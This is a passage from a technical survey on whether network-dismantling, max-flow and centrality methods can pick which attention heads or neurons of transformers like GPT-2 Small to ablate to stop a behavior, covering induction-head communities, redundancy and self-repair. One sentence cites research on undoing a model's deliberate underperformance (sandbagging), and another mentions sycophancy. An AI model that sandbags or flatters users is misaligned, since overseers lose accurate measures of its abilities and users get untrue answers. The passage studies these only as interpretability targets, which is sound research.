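The collective influence ranking depends on the radius ℓ. At ℓ = 1, the MLP layers lead by 16 percent. At ℓ = 2, their scores drop to zero because no node is two steps away from them, and all 144 heads tie. If an engineer uses ℓ = 2 anyway and breaks the tie at random, the heads left in that layer then have 10 nodes at distance 2 instead of 11, so the next removal comes from a different layer. The procedure therefore cycles through the layers, removing one head from each. After 132 removals, one head per layer is left and all 26 remaining nodes connect to one another, so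 every score is zero and the procedure can no longer rank the nodes.

Dismantling usually aims to shrink the largest connected piece to a tenth of the network, which here means 15 nodes. The remaining nodes always form a single connected piece unless they are all heads from one layer, and a layer has only 12 heads. Removing 142 nodes therefore always leaves a connected piece of 16, while removing any 143 meets the target, so choosing nodes at random works exactly as well as the best algorithm. Those 143 nodes are 90.5 percent of the network, whereas the better methods in Yang and colleagues' benchmark typically needed to remove 10 to 15 percent. Breaking all the cycles first would take 145 removals, two more than the target requires.

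The random-graph formula gives a threshold of 1 − 1/(147.04 − 1), or 99.3 percent, which is all but one of the nodes. This figure is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that loops are rare, and in this graph almost any three nodes form one. Morone and Makse similarly expect collective influence to work on real networks as long as loops are not too dense.

Replacing each MLP layer with its 3,072 neurons doesn't help, because 90 percent of the resulting graph's 37,010 nodes still have to be removed. The degree ranking reverses, however, even though the model is the same. Heads now come first, with 36,998 connections each, compared with 33,938 for a neuron. MLP layers led the first ranking only because each transformer layer contained one MLP node and twelve heads.

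### Separating the input from the output

It would be enough for the engineer to stop information from getting from the prompt to the next token, without breaking the network into pieces. Graph theory describes this problem in terms of flows and cuts. Each edge has a capacity, the most it can carry. A flow assigns an amount to each edge so that no edge exceeds its capacity and, as *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) formally states, every node except the source and the target passes on exactly what it receives. The maximum flow is the most that can travel from source to target. A cut splits the nodes into two groups, with the source in one and the target in the other. Its size is the total capacity of the edges leading from the source's group to the target's.

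By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the maximum flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut. The flow can't exceed the capacity of any cut, because all of it has to cross every cut. To show that some cut matches the maximum flow, we can keep adding flow along any route with spare capacity, rerouting earlier flow where that helps, until no such route is left. The nodes still within reach of the source then form one side of a cut whose edges are all full. *I-CARE* (2026), a paper on making text-to-image models unlearn concepts, draws the practical consequence that the minimum total capacity we have to remove to block the source from the target equals the maximum flow. Unlike dismantling, this problem has fast exact solutions.

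On the GPT-2 graph, let every edge have capacity 1. One unit can travel straight from input to output and one more through each of the 156 components, for a flow of 157. Cutting all 157 edges that leave the input blocks all flow, so 157 is also the size of the smallest cut. The engineer can instead pick a depth and cut the direct edge from input to output, the input's edges to the components before that depth, and the output's edges from the components after it. Counting every way of dividing the heads within a layer, there are 49,153 cuts of this size, and all of them make the output independent of the input. A horizontal cut halfway up the model, between the first six layers and the last six, is far larger because it has to sever all 79 × 79 = 6,241 edges that cross the line.

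Removing components can't separate the input from the output, because an edge connects them directly. This edge matches a real path in the model, which Elhage and colleagues call the direct path, where a token's vector goes down the stream to the unembedding without any layer acting on it. This path can affect only how likely each token is to follow the current one, as "Obama" follows "Barack". If the engineer cuts the edge, a node cut becomes possible, but it must include all 156 components, because each one alone connects the input to the output.

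At each of the 12 layers, a path can go through one of the 12 heads or none, and then through the MLP layer or past it. This gives 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion, paths from input to output. Ablating a head removes one path in 13, and ablating an MLP layer removes half. Ablating ten MLP layers still leaves 93 trillion paths.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, made the same count of paths for image classifiers built from residual blocks, which add their output to their input as transformer layers do. A network of *n* blocks has 2ⁿ paths, and deleting a block leaves half of them. An older design that doesn't add the input back has only one path. Deleting any single layer from a network of that kind reduced its accuracy to chance, whereas deleting one block from a 54-block residual network usually made no noticeable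 difference. With ten blocks deleted, the residual network still misclassified only about a fifth of the images.

Counting paths, a purely structural measure, is nevertheless a poor guide to what matters, because most of the paths were hardly used during training. More than 95 percent of the paths in that network run through 19 to 35 blocks, but Veit and colleagues found that paths longer than about 20 blocks contribute almost nothing to the gradient, the signal the network learns from.

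### The same model with the stream drawn in

Li and colleagues point out that any model has many equivalent graphs. The more familiar way to draw a transformer represents the residual stream as a series of nodes, one after each layer. The components of layer 7 read from stream node 6 and write to stream node 7, and an edge from one stream node to the next stands for the part of the vector that passes through unchanged. This graph has 170 nodes and computes exactly the same thing as the other graph.

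Every path from input to output now goes through all 12 stream nodes, so removing any one of them disconnects the input from the output. The node after layer 6 has 84 nodes before it and 85 after it, so its betweenness is 84 × 85 = 7,140. Every head and MLP layer still has a betweenness of zero, because the shortest path always follows the stream and bypasses them.

Removing a stream node erases the running vector, including everything the model has computed so far. In GPT-2 Small, the node after layer 6 holds 768 numbers for each token, and 18,432 neurons and 72 heads have written to it. Elhage and colleagues call such places "bottleneck activations" and expect them to be unusually hard to interpret. If the wiring diagram leaves out the stream, an engineer has to remove nearly everything to break the network apart. Removing any one of a dozen nodes is enough when the diagram includes the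 stream, but doing so also destroys the model.

### Where the epidemic analogy breaks down

Network dismantling can work from a bare list of contacts because epidemics are simple in ways that computation is not.

In most contact networks, infection can pass either way along an edge, but in a transformer information only moves forward. The longest possible path in GPT-2 Small has 25 steps. Collective influence is meant to bring the growth factor λ of long walks down to 1. If walks have to follow the direction of the edges, none can continue past the output, so λ is zero and the model already counts as dismantled before the engineer removes anything.

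A virus also needs only one open path, whereas a component in a transformer may need several inputs at once or respond in proportion to their sum. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) classify a component's incoming connections by how the component combines them. In an OR gate any one input is enough, in an AND gate all of them are necessary, and in an ADDER gate each contributes its own share. They looked for these gates in GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John task, removed one or two connections into the same component, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For AND gates, removing one connection had about as much effect as removing two. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing a second connection added substantially to the effect of removing the first.

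Only the OR gate behaves like contagion. Chen and colleagues derive the smallest set of connections whose removal does the most damage to a task, and it contains every OR connection, every ADDER connection and just one from each AND gate. A rule that treats all connections as open routes for a virus would waste removals on the AND gates. The ADDER gates contributed most to the output, and there a partial cut gives a partial effect, which percolation theory has no place for. (The ablation test is less independent than it looks, because the procedure for labeling the gates already relies on how the output responds when a connection is corrupted or restored.)

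Vaccinating someone never helps a disease spread, but ablating a component can strengthen the behavior it was supposed to stop, because some components suppress that behavior. Suppose that one head adds 5 to the logit of an insult and a later neuron, responding to that head, subtracts 4. Removing the neuron raises the net contribution from 1 to 5. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of neurons and heads that clear space in the residual stream by writing the negative of what they read. It is less certain how often this matters. Oskin searched for components whose removal would make the model predict a token they had been suppressing, and found none.

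The last difference is that the diagram stays fixed while the information moving through it changes with every prompt. A head computes new attention weights for each text, so a connection that carries the decisive information in one sentence may carry nothing useful in the next. Oskin notes that the sets of eight units that were enough for a prediction have to be active for that particular token, and that the model as a whole needs far more units. The connectivity of the graph therefore has little to do with whether a behavior survives. Ablating 12 connections reduced GPT-2 Small's toxicity, for example, but left 99.9 percent of the edges in place.

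### Can edge weights rescue the approach?

Network researchers would reply that an unweighted graph is uninformative when nearly every edge exists, and that weighting edges by how much they carry will make the weak ones negligible and reveal bottlenecks. Max-flow is well suited to this because it takes edge capacities as input.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020) tried something close to it in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. Their nodes are tokens at successive layers, and an edge's capacity is the weight with which one token attends to another, averaged over the heads. To account for the residual stream, they average the attention matrix with the identity matrix, which gives each token a strong edge to itself in the next layer. A token's score is the maximum flow between it and the position where the model gives its answer. A single route carries no more than its weakest edge allows,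 and routes that share an edge must share its capacity.

In a small transformer trained to tell whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, attention flow scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the effects of blanking out one word at a time, against 0.29 for the raw attention weights of the last layer. But in a larger model trained on movie reviews, all the attention scores tested had correlations of only about 0.1 with the gradient for each word.

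*Generalized Attention Flow* repairs two weaknesses. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, start from the fact that the maximum flow is often not unique, so two solvers can give the same token different scores. They add a penalty for each edge,

−μ [log *f* + log(*u* − *f*)]

where *f* is the flow on the edge, *u* is its capacity and μ is a small positive number. The penalty grows without limit as the flow approaches zero or the capacity, which leaves exactly one best solution. They also bring the answer into the capacities. In the most successful version, each attention weight is multiplied by its gradient, meaning the rate at which the output changes with that weight. Masking the top-scored words in movie reviews from IMDB then lowered the probability of the model's answer by 0.498 on average, compared with 0.313 for plain attention flow. This version had the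 largest drop on four of five datasets and lost to two other methods on Yelp reviews.

These methods have limits for choosing what to disable that better capacities won't remove. They score input words and average over the heads, so they can't identify which head to ablate. Capacities also can't be negative, and Azarkhalili and Libbrecht set every negative product to zero, which discards the connections that count against the answer. The deepest mismatch is that these methods assume flow is conserved, like water that is gone from the other pipes once it goes down one. Reading the residual stream doesn't use anything up, so what one head writes stays available to every later component unless something deletes it.

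All of this work used models that read a text in both directions. In a model that predicts the next token, each position can attend only to earlier ones, and Abnar and Zuidema warned that flow would then favor the start of the text. Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, replaced individual words in prompts and measured the change in the answer. They found this bias in Qwen3 models, where attention flow ranked the words purely by position, from first to last, in 383 of 384 prompts.

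The reason is the same abundance of paths that defeated the unweighted rules. If all edges have capacity *c*, the maximum flow from position *s* to an answer at position *t* is

*c* × (*t* − *s* + 1)

so it depends on distance and nothing else. In a 28-layer model there are 28 routes to the answer from the token just before it, and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back. Real attention weights are far from equal, but for one of the models Jin and colleagues found that the flow exactly matched the total capacity of the last-layer edges into the answer position from the word or anything after it. The smallest cut had once again ended up at the model's exit.

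They got much better results by ignoring all routes but one. Their score adds up 1/capacity along each route, so a single weak edge counts heavily against a route, and uses only the route with the lowest total. Its rank correlation with the effects of replacing words was 0.52 to 0.68, only slightly below the agreement between two different replacements of the same word, which was 0.59 to 0.71. This suggests that edge weights are informative about a transformer, at least for prompts of up to about 300 tokens and models of up to 4 billion parameters. But the best route only shows how information travels now, and an engineer who blocks it needs to know what the other routes would carry afterward. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) keeps flow conservation but filters the attention graph down to routes that lead to the answer. That paper, too, does not claim that attention fully explains the model's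 reasoning.

Attention can't supply the weights for the 158-node graph, because the graph joins components, not words. One candidate is the "virtual weights" described by Elhage and colleagues, the product of the matrix one component uses to write to the residual stream and the matrix a later component uses to read from it. Virtual weights measure how much of the first component's output the second can pick up. Heads usually read and write in small subspaces of the stream, 64 dimensions out of 768 in GPT-2 Small, so two heads can share an edge but hardly interact. However, according to a later article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, components that never interact on real text can still have large virtual weights between them.

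Any set of weights also describes the model before the cut, and later components change their output in response to the cut. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on the Columbia University website, points out that this response is nonlinear, so subtracting the lost term from the old sum doesn't give the new one. Holme and colleagues' remedy for outdated rankings would apply here too, but recalculating after each removal would require measuring the altered model again each time. The weights would then have to come from the trained model itself, as they do in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), and ablation would have to show whether targets chosen using those weights are better than random ones.

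## Can a graph measured from the trained model pick better targets?

GPT-2 Small has the same 11,611 connections before and after training, but training changes how much each one matters. Researchers measure this by comparing the trained weights to see which components can respond to one another's output, recording activations to see which components vary together, or ablating one component at a time to see which others change.

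With these methods, the same two heads can be connected in one graph and not in another. Suppose head A in layer 1 writes into exactly the directions that head B in layer 5 reads. A graph built from weights connects them, but if A is active only on text with web addresses, that edge carries nothing on most prompts. Suppose also that head C, in layer 5, responds to quotation marks just as B does. A graph built from activations connects B and C, even though heads in the same layer can't read each other's output. If head D gives B the same information as A, ablating A leaves B unchanged, so a graph built from interventions has no edge between A and B, even on text with web addresses.

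Activation graphs also miss steady contributions, because a value that doesn't vary can't correlate with anything. Intervention graphs depend on the prompt and on the replacement value, as any ablation does. Weights don't depend on a prompt, so a graph built from them also covers behaviors that nobody has thought to test, but it doesn't show which behavior an edge serves.

### A map drawn from the weights

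*The Communication Map of a Transformer*, from August 2026, scores every pair of components in which one writes to the residual stream before the other reads it. The score is the coupling coefficient

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

where W is the matrix with which the earlier component writes, R is the matrix with which the later one reads, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The product RW is the "virtual weights" of Elhage and colleagues, and dividing by the two norms keeps C between 0 and 1. For two neurons, C is the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction one writes in and the direction the other reads from. A head uses up to 64 directions for each, and C then combines all the angles:

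C² = Σ pₖ qₗ cos²θₖₗ

Here pₖ is the share of the reader's squared weight that falls on its k-th direction, qₗ is the same for the writer's l-th direction, and θₖₗ is the angle between those directions. Suppose a writer puts 80 percent of its squared weight on direction x and 20 percent on y, while a reader splits its squared weight equally between x and z, and all three directions are perpendicular. They share only x, so C² is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and C is about 0.63. If the two components had random orientations in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional stream, C² would average 1/768, which corresponds to a C of about 0.04.

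In an untrained GPT-2, about 2 percent of head pairs score clearly above chance and 2 percent clearly below. Training moves most pairs away from chance, either up or down. A later head can use an earlier head's output in its query (what it looks for), its keys (which tokens match), or its values (the content it copies). In the key channel, 55 percent of the trained model's pairs score above chance and 34 percent score below. The two heads in a below-chance pair use directions that barely overlap.

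So many pairs score above chance that using chance as the threshold would keep nearly half of all candidate edges. The map therefore includes an edge only when a pair's score is exceptionally high compared with other pairs in the same channel and the same number of layers apart. GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, which gives 28,512 candidate edges across the three channels, and 1,051 of them pass. Two heads without an edge may still communicate, because an edge marks only an unusually strong connection.

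The resulting graph looks much more like the networks that dismantling methods can handle. Its giant component contains 133 of the 144 heads and 717 linked pairs, or 7.5 percent of the possible ones, so a head has 10.8 neighbors on average. Heads in the first two layers mostly send links to many later heads, while heads in the middle and later layers mostly receive them. Half of the links span five layers or more, and two heads in adjacent layers are about half as likely to be linked as two heads at least seven layers apart.

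The heads also form communities, groups with more links among themselves than expected by chance. A standard algorithm finds five, with 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, and each spans at least eight of the model's twelve layers. Nine of ten runs with different random seeds gave five communities, though some heads switched between them. The share of link weight inside communities is 28 percentage points higher than expected by chance. If links were spread evenly over the heads, the chance share would be about 21 percent, so roughly half of the link weight would run between communities. They are therefore much more connected to each other than the two cliques joined by a single bridge.

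### Removing a whole community

The 30-head community contains all five heads whose attention patterns mark them as induction heads. To test whether the community also performs induction, the experiment used prompts of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. A model can predict the second block only by copying, so the drop in loss from the first block to the second measures induction. The experiment then mean-ablated chosen heads and, for comparison, random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

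| Heads ablated in GPT-2 Small | Number | Induction removed | Median for matched random sets | Added loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 |
| One previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| The other members | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.21 |
| Previous-token head and other members | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.51 |

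The previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one, which induction heads rely on to find what followed the current token last time. It has the strongest coupling of any head into the keys of all five induction heads, yet removing it alone does almost nothing. Removing the group's 24 other members also does little, and removing one of the five random comparison sets did more damage, at 36.1 percent. Removing all 25 together eliminates most of the model's induction, even though the five induction heads remain in place. A ranking based on removing one head at a time would have missed most of this group.

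The community was a good target because its heads carry out induction, not because removing them broke the graph apart. If the community's links are typical, the other 103 heads still have about nine neighbors each after the removal, far too many for the giant component to disappear.

The map didn't show that function, either. This community was chosen because it contained the known induction heads. An engineer who didn't know of any such heads could ablate each community in turn, which would take only five trials in GPT-2 Small. The paper tested just one, so it is unclear whether the other four are equally specialized.

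In larger models, communities can be a coarse guide to where to cut. The next table uses two sets of random controls. One has the same number of heads in each layer as the community, and the other has the same total number of heads, all from outside the community. Pythia is a family of open research models from the nonprofit EleutherAI, which also made GPT-Neo.

| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Whole community | Random, same layers | Random, outside community |
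|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

GPT-2 Medium gives the map its strongest support, since removing the model's five induction heads hardly reduces induction, while removing a community of 47 heads nearly ends it. In GPT-2 Large, the community is a quarter of all heads, and removing it adds 4.8 to the loss on ordinary text, so the model has lost much more than copying. (A figure above 100 percent means that the model predicts the repeated block worse than the original one.) In GPT-Neo, almost any removal stops induction, and the paper doesn't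 count that model as evidence.

Pythia-2.8B is the hardest case to interpret. The community contains 43 percent of the heads and more than half of those in each of 17 layers, so no control outside the community can match its number of heads per layer. The layer-matched control had to take 222 of its 443 heads from the community itself. It removed 90.5 percent of induction, so ablating half of the community is apparently enough when combined with other heads from the same layers. The control from outside the community removed only 2.9 percent, but its heads were distributed differently across layers. Neither comparison can show whether the effect depends on membership in the community or on position in the model.

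None of these controls matched the degrees of the community's heads. If those heads have more connections than average, degree alone might explain part of the damage. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) made a degree-matched comparison in a different setting. It found that heads chosen by change in community connectivity were better targets than degree-matched heads for undoing deliberate underperformance.

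The map can also lead from known heads to the neurons that feed them. Ranking GPT-2 Small's neurons by their coupling into the five induction heads and ablating the top 100 removed less than 1 percent of induction. Ablating the top 1,000, or 2.7 percent of all neurons, removed 19.5 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for matched random neurons. The ranking clearly finds relevant neurons, but no small group of them matters much. (The paper also uses the coupling scores to find two directions in the residual stream that induction depends on.)

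### Heads that are active together

The map shows which connections the weights allow, but activations come closer to showing which ones the model uses on a given text. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) tested whether heads that are active together also do a job together. For each of 2,000 texts, Xu recorded the largest attention weight that each head gave to any token and marked the head as focused if this weight was above the head's own median. Xu then used a statistical model to estimate how well each head's mark predicted every other head's, with the remaining heads held fixed. Xu grouped the heads by clustering these estimates, set the output of one group to zero, and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random groups of the same size.

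On ordinary text, the method found groups of heads that affected the models' predictions. Removing 10 heads from OLMo 1B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, cut its next-token accuracy from 27.8 to 10.4 percent, while removing any of the random groups slightly improved its loss. Removing 9 heads from Pythia 1B cut accuracy from 27.9 to 21.1 percent and lowered the correct token's logit by 3, although the average loss barely changed. Both groups are in the first few layers, while the random heads come from any layer, so part of the difference may come from removing early heads rather than these particular ones. Two more tests, on an artificial copying task, showed smaller effects. OLMo got only 1 percent of those answers right before ablation, so there was little behavior to remove.

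The method failed on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of the 64 alternative MLPs in each layer. Xu found no groups on ordinary text until he sorted the texts by their routes through the model. One of the resulting groups, with 22 heads, was statistically convincing, but removing it improved the model's predictions, especially on texts outside the category where he had found it. Heads may be active together because the same earlier component drives them, or because they all add a similar signal that the rest of the model cancels. An edge in an activation graph doesn't distinguish these cases from cooperation.

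The groups also depended on the text used to find them. In the same model, groups found on artificial text and on ordinary text overlapped barely more than they would by chance, so an engineer would have to remeasure the activation graph for each kind of prompt.

Attention patterns can mislead in the same way. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the experimenters expected two heads in layer 30 to specialize in different types of sycophancy. Ablating them had almost no effect on any type. Another head in the same layer did matter, but the experimenters learned this only by ablating it. Xu also found that early in Pythia's training, the previous-token heads already had a sharp attention pattern, but removing them did no harm.

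### Edges measured by ablation

An intervention graph avoids that problem by drawing an edge only where removing one component changes another. Rocchetti (2025), in *Modeling Transformers as complex networks to analyze learning dynamics*, built one for Pythia-14M, a model with six layers of four heads each. The prompt was a passage about the Dursleys, Harry Potter's relatives, that ends at "The Durs", so the model should continue with "ley". Rocchetti set one component's output to zero, reran the model, and measured the cosine similarity between each later component's output before and after the change. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way. If the similarity fell below a threshold, the two components were joined by an edge with a weight of 1 minus the similarity.

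Rocchetti repeated this at 143 points during training. For almost all of that time, the token embedding and the first MLP layer influenced the most other components. Most components had a betweenness of zero. The next three MLP layers and the heads of one early layer had the highest betweenness throughout, while other components, including several heads in the following layer, gained or lost importance during training.

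Betweenness is hard to interpret on this graph because each edge measures a total effect. If component A influences component C only through B, ablating A still changes C, so the graph can contain a direct edge from A to C, and the shortest path then skips B. B may therefore have a betweenness of zero even though it relays all the information. Edge ablation would isolate direct effects, but it takes one run per connection. On Li and colleagues' graph of GPT-2 Small, that is 11,611 runs per prompt, compared with 157 for ablating the input and each component.

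Cosine similarity also ignores size, so a component whose output shrinks by half without changing direction gets no edge. Rocchetti notes that the graph comes from a single prompt and might change with another replacement value. The study used its measures to follow how the model learned and didn't test whether removing the most central components was the best way to stop the completion.

### Can the architecture create bottlenecks?

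If transformers differ in how concentrated their computation is, some may have weak points that others lack. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, Alibaba's model family. In Pythia, every head computes its own keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance until performance on a task fell by 80 percent.

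| Task | Pythia 160M / 1.4B / 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B / 1.5B / 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the Mary and John sentences | 5 / 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Copying from a repeated random sequence | no ability / 22 / 28 | 2 / 6 / 6 |
| Recalling facts that each model knows | 135 / 36 / 4 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Recalling facts that the whole family knows | 135 / 50 / 93 | 1 / 1 / 1 |

In network terms, Qwen2.5 looks like a network with hubs. The difference is striking for recalled facts, where the smallest Pythia model keeps enough of its performance until 135 of its 144 heads are gone. Pythia-6.9B depends heavily on which facts the test includes, needing 4 removals on one set and 93 on the other. (For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the paper's text gives eight removals where its table gives one.)

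The gap may come partly from how removals are counted. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, six heads share each set of keys and values, so silencing one set disables all six. If every removal in the copying task did this, six removals would disable up to 36 heads, more than the 22 needed in Pythia-1.4B. For the recalled facts, the one removal would count as six heads, which is still far below 50.

A more serious problem for an engineer is that the bottleneck is in the first layer of the two larger Qwen2.5 models, both for the Mary and John sentences and for facts. Every later layer uses that layer's output, and Venkatesh doesn't report how removing the bottleneck head affects unrelated text. The control removed a random head from the middle of the model, which shows that the bottleneck head matters but not that it is specific to the task. Removing it could block the behavior by breaking the whole model, as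 removing a residual stream node does.

Venkatesh also acknowledges that the two families differ in training data, tokenizers and training methods. To attribute the bottleneck to grouped-query attention, we would need to compare two models that differ only in that respect. If the explanation holds, it matters well beyond Qwen2.5, because most large models now in use share keys and values in this or a similar way.

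### What would the dismantling rules select?

On the communication map, ranking by degree would probably favor the early heads that many other heads read from. Acquaintance immunization would lead to the same heads if the engineer picked a head at random and then picked one of the heads it reads from. If the engineer instead picked one of the heads that read from it, the method would lead to the receiving heads in later layers.

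Ranking heads by betweenness would instead favor those in the middle, such as heads that pass information from broadcasters to receivers. First-layer heads would have zero betweenness if paths follow the direction of computation, because no head comes before them and so they can't lie on a path between two others. The previous-token head in GPT-2 Small is in such a middle position, and removing it alone reduced the model's induction by 1.9 percent.

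Collective influence fits the map better than it fits the full wiring diagram, but still not well. Hu and colleagues describe it as among the best methods on sparse networks and say its radius is usually 2 or 3. In a random network with 133 nodes and an average of 10.8 neighbors per node, about 54 percent of the other nodes are exactly two steps from any given node. A score with radius 2 would therefore cover more than half of the network, and one head's surroundings would differ little from another's. The method also assumes that loops are rare, but they are common at this density.

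The early broadcasters might be poor targets even if a rule identified them perfectly. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits a model's weight matrices into small pieces, traced the pieces that help predict a closing angle bracket. One piece in layer 3's attention output had strong effects on many later pieces. Ablating it essentially destroyed the prediction, while ablating all the other pieces from the same attention output only lowered the bracket's probability from 54.7 to 49.8 percent. This is probably because the piece sets the typical size of later activations, not because it does anything sophisticated. A degree ranking would select it for almost any behavior.

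Different tasks can share a head for different reasons. Li and Subramani found three heads that belonged to the circuits of all six of their tasks in Llama-3.2-3B. One behaved as an attention sink, a head that sends most of its attention to a token such as the first one, whatever the text contains. Another attended to the digits in addition problems and to the names in sentences like the one about Mary and John, so it did relevant work in very different tasks. In the sycophancy study, too, the two most influential heads in layer 22 contributed to every type of sycophancy. Cutting them could help block all of the types, as long as the heads don't do much else.

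Centrality can also help find parts that a model doesn't need. *LLM-Rank* (Hoffmann, Budhathoki and Kleindessner, 2024) scored MLP neurons with a version of PageRank, which ranks a node highly when other highly ranked nodes link to it, and removed the lowest-scoring ones. With 10 percent of their neurons removed this way, small image classifiers kept 91.7 percent of their original accuracy, compared with 88.4 percent when neurons were ranked by activation size and 85.4 percent when they were removed at random. Averaged over removals of 10 to 50 percent, the graph-based ranking was only 1.2 percent better than ranking by activation size. Its score already includes activation size, so the connections themselves contributed little.

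A search of preprints on December 6, 2026 found no experiment that selected parts of a transformer by betweenness, acquaintance immunization or collective influence and removed them to stop a behavior. Degree has come closest to a direct test. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) linked neurons by how closely their activations varied together and found that disabling the best-connected ones did far more general damage than disabling random ones. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling groups of co-active neurons, less than 2 percent of the total, harmed models by varying amounts. Neither result shows that a selection rule can remove one behavior and spare the rest.

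Such a test would take little compute on GPT-2 Small, where a consumer graphics card can produce the communication map in 15 seconds. The benchmark for any rule limited to five removals is removing the five induction heads, which eliminates 60.8 percent of induction and raises loss on ordinary text by 0.09.

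## Why does a behavior survive the loss of the components that produce it?

Removing five induction heads eliminated most of the induction in GPT-2 Small but hardly any in GPT-2 Medium. A behavior can survive such a loss because other components were already producing it (redundancy) or because they changed their output after the removal (self-repair).

Suppose a model writes an insult whenever its attention heads add a total of at least 3 to the insult's logit. If heads A and B each add 4, the insult survives the removal of A through redundancy, because B still adds 4. If A adds 4 and B adds nothing, the insult can survive through self-repair, in which B starts adding 3 when A is missing. An engineer who lists every head's contribution in the intact model will notice B in the first case but overlook it in the second. To tell the two apart, the engineer can remove A and freeze all the other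 components at their original outputs. The insult will still appear if it survived through redundancy, but not if it depended on self-repair.

*Interpretability in the Wild* describes an extreme form of redundancy in which two identical circuits run in parallel and either is enough to produce the behavior. The paper argues that perfect copies are unlikely across everything a model does, because training provides little incentive to keep them, but more likely on a single narrow task. Small models can also tolerate large losses. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained a ten-layer transformer without MLP layers to continue number sequences, then tested it on sequences with some of the numbers corrupted. On average across layers, removing four, six or all eight heads in one layer left accuracy close to normal. This result doesn't show whether redundancy or self-repair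 preserved the accuracy, and the average could hide a layer that matters a great deal.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers discovered self-repair by accident. In the Mary and John task, three "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports ablating all three at once to check that the search had not missed any similar heads. The margin (the correct name's logit minus the other name's) fell by only 5 percent, because eight other heads, called "backup name movers", were now supplying the name. Before the ablation, four of these behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one mostly copied the wrong name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

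The paper suggested that dropout was responsible. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which would reward a model for having backups. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same backup behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

McGrath and colleagues gave a language model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. They expected the answer's logit to fall by at least as much as the layer had contributed directly, since the ablation should also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, it fell by less. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to raise the answer's logit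 more than it had before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less. When a middle layer was ablated, the two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads and ordinary text instead of whole layers and factual prompts. They define self-repair as

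self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's own contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair in several model families, testing each head on the 2 percent of tokens where it contributed most. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, self-repair exceeded the head's contribution, so the model predicted the correct token better without the head. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

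### Mechanisms of self-repair

Part of the repair comes from simple arithmetic. The rescaling step before the unembedding, called LayerNorm, divides the residual stream by a number *S* that is proportional to the stream's length. A head that supports the leading prediction usually writes in a similar direction to other components, so removing it shortens the stream. Dividing by the smaller number *S*′ then amplifies everything that is left:

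change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in the head's contribution

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and removing it makes *S*/*S*′ equal to 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so a 2 percent rescaling offsets more than half of the loss even though no other component changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough indication, that rescaling offsets around 30 percent of a head's contribution on average.

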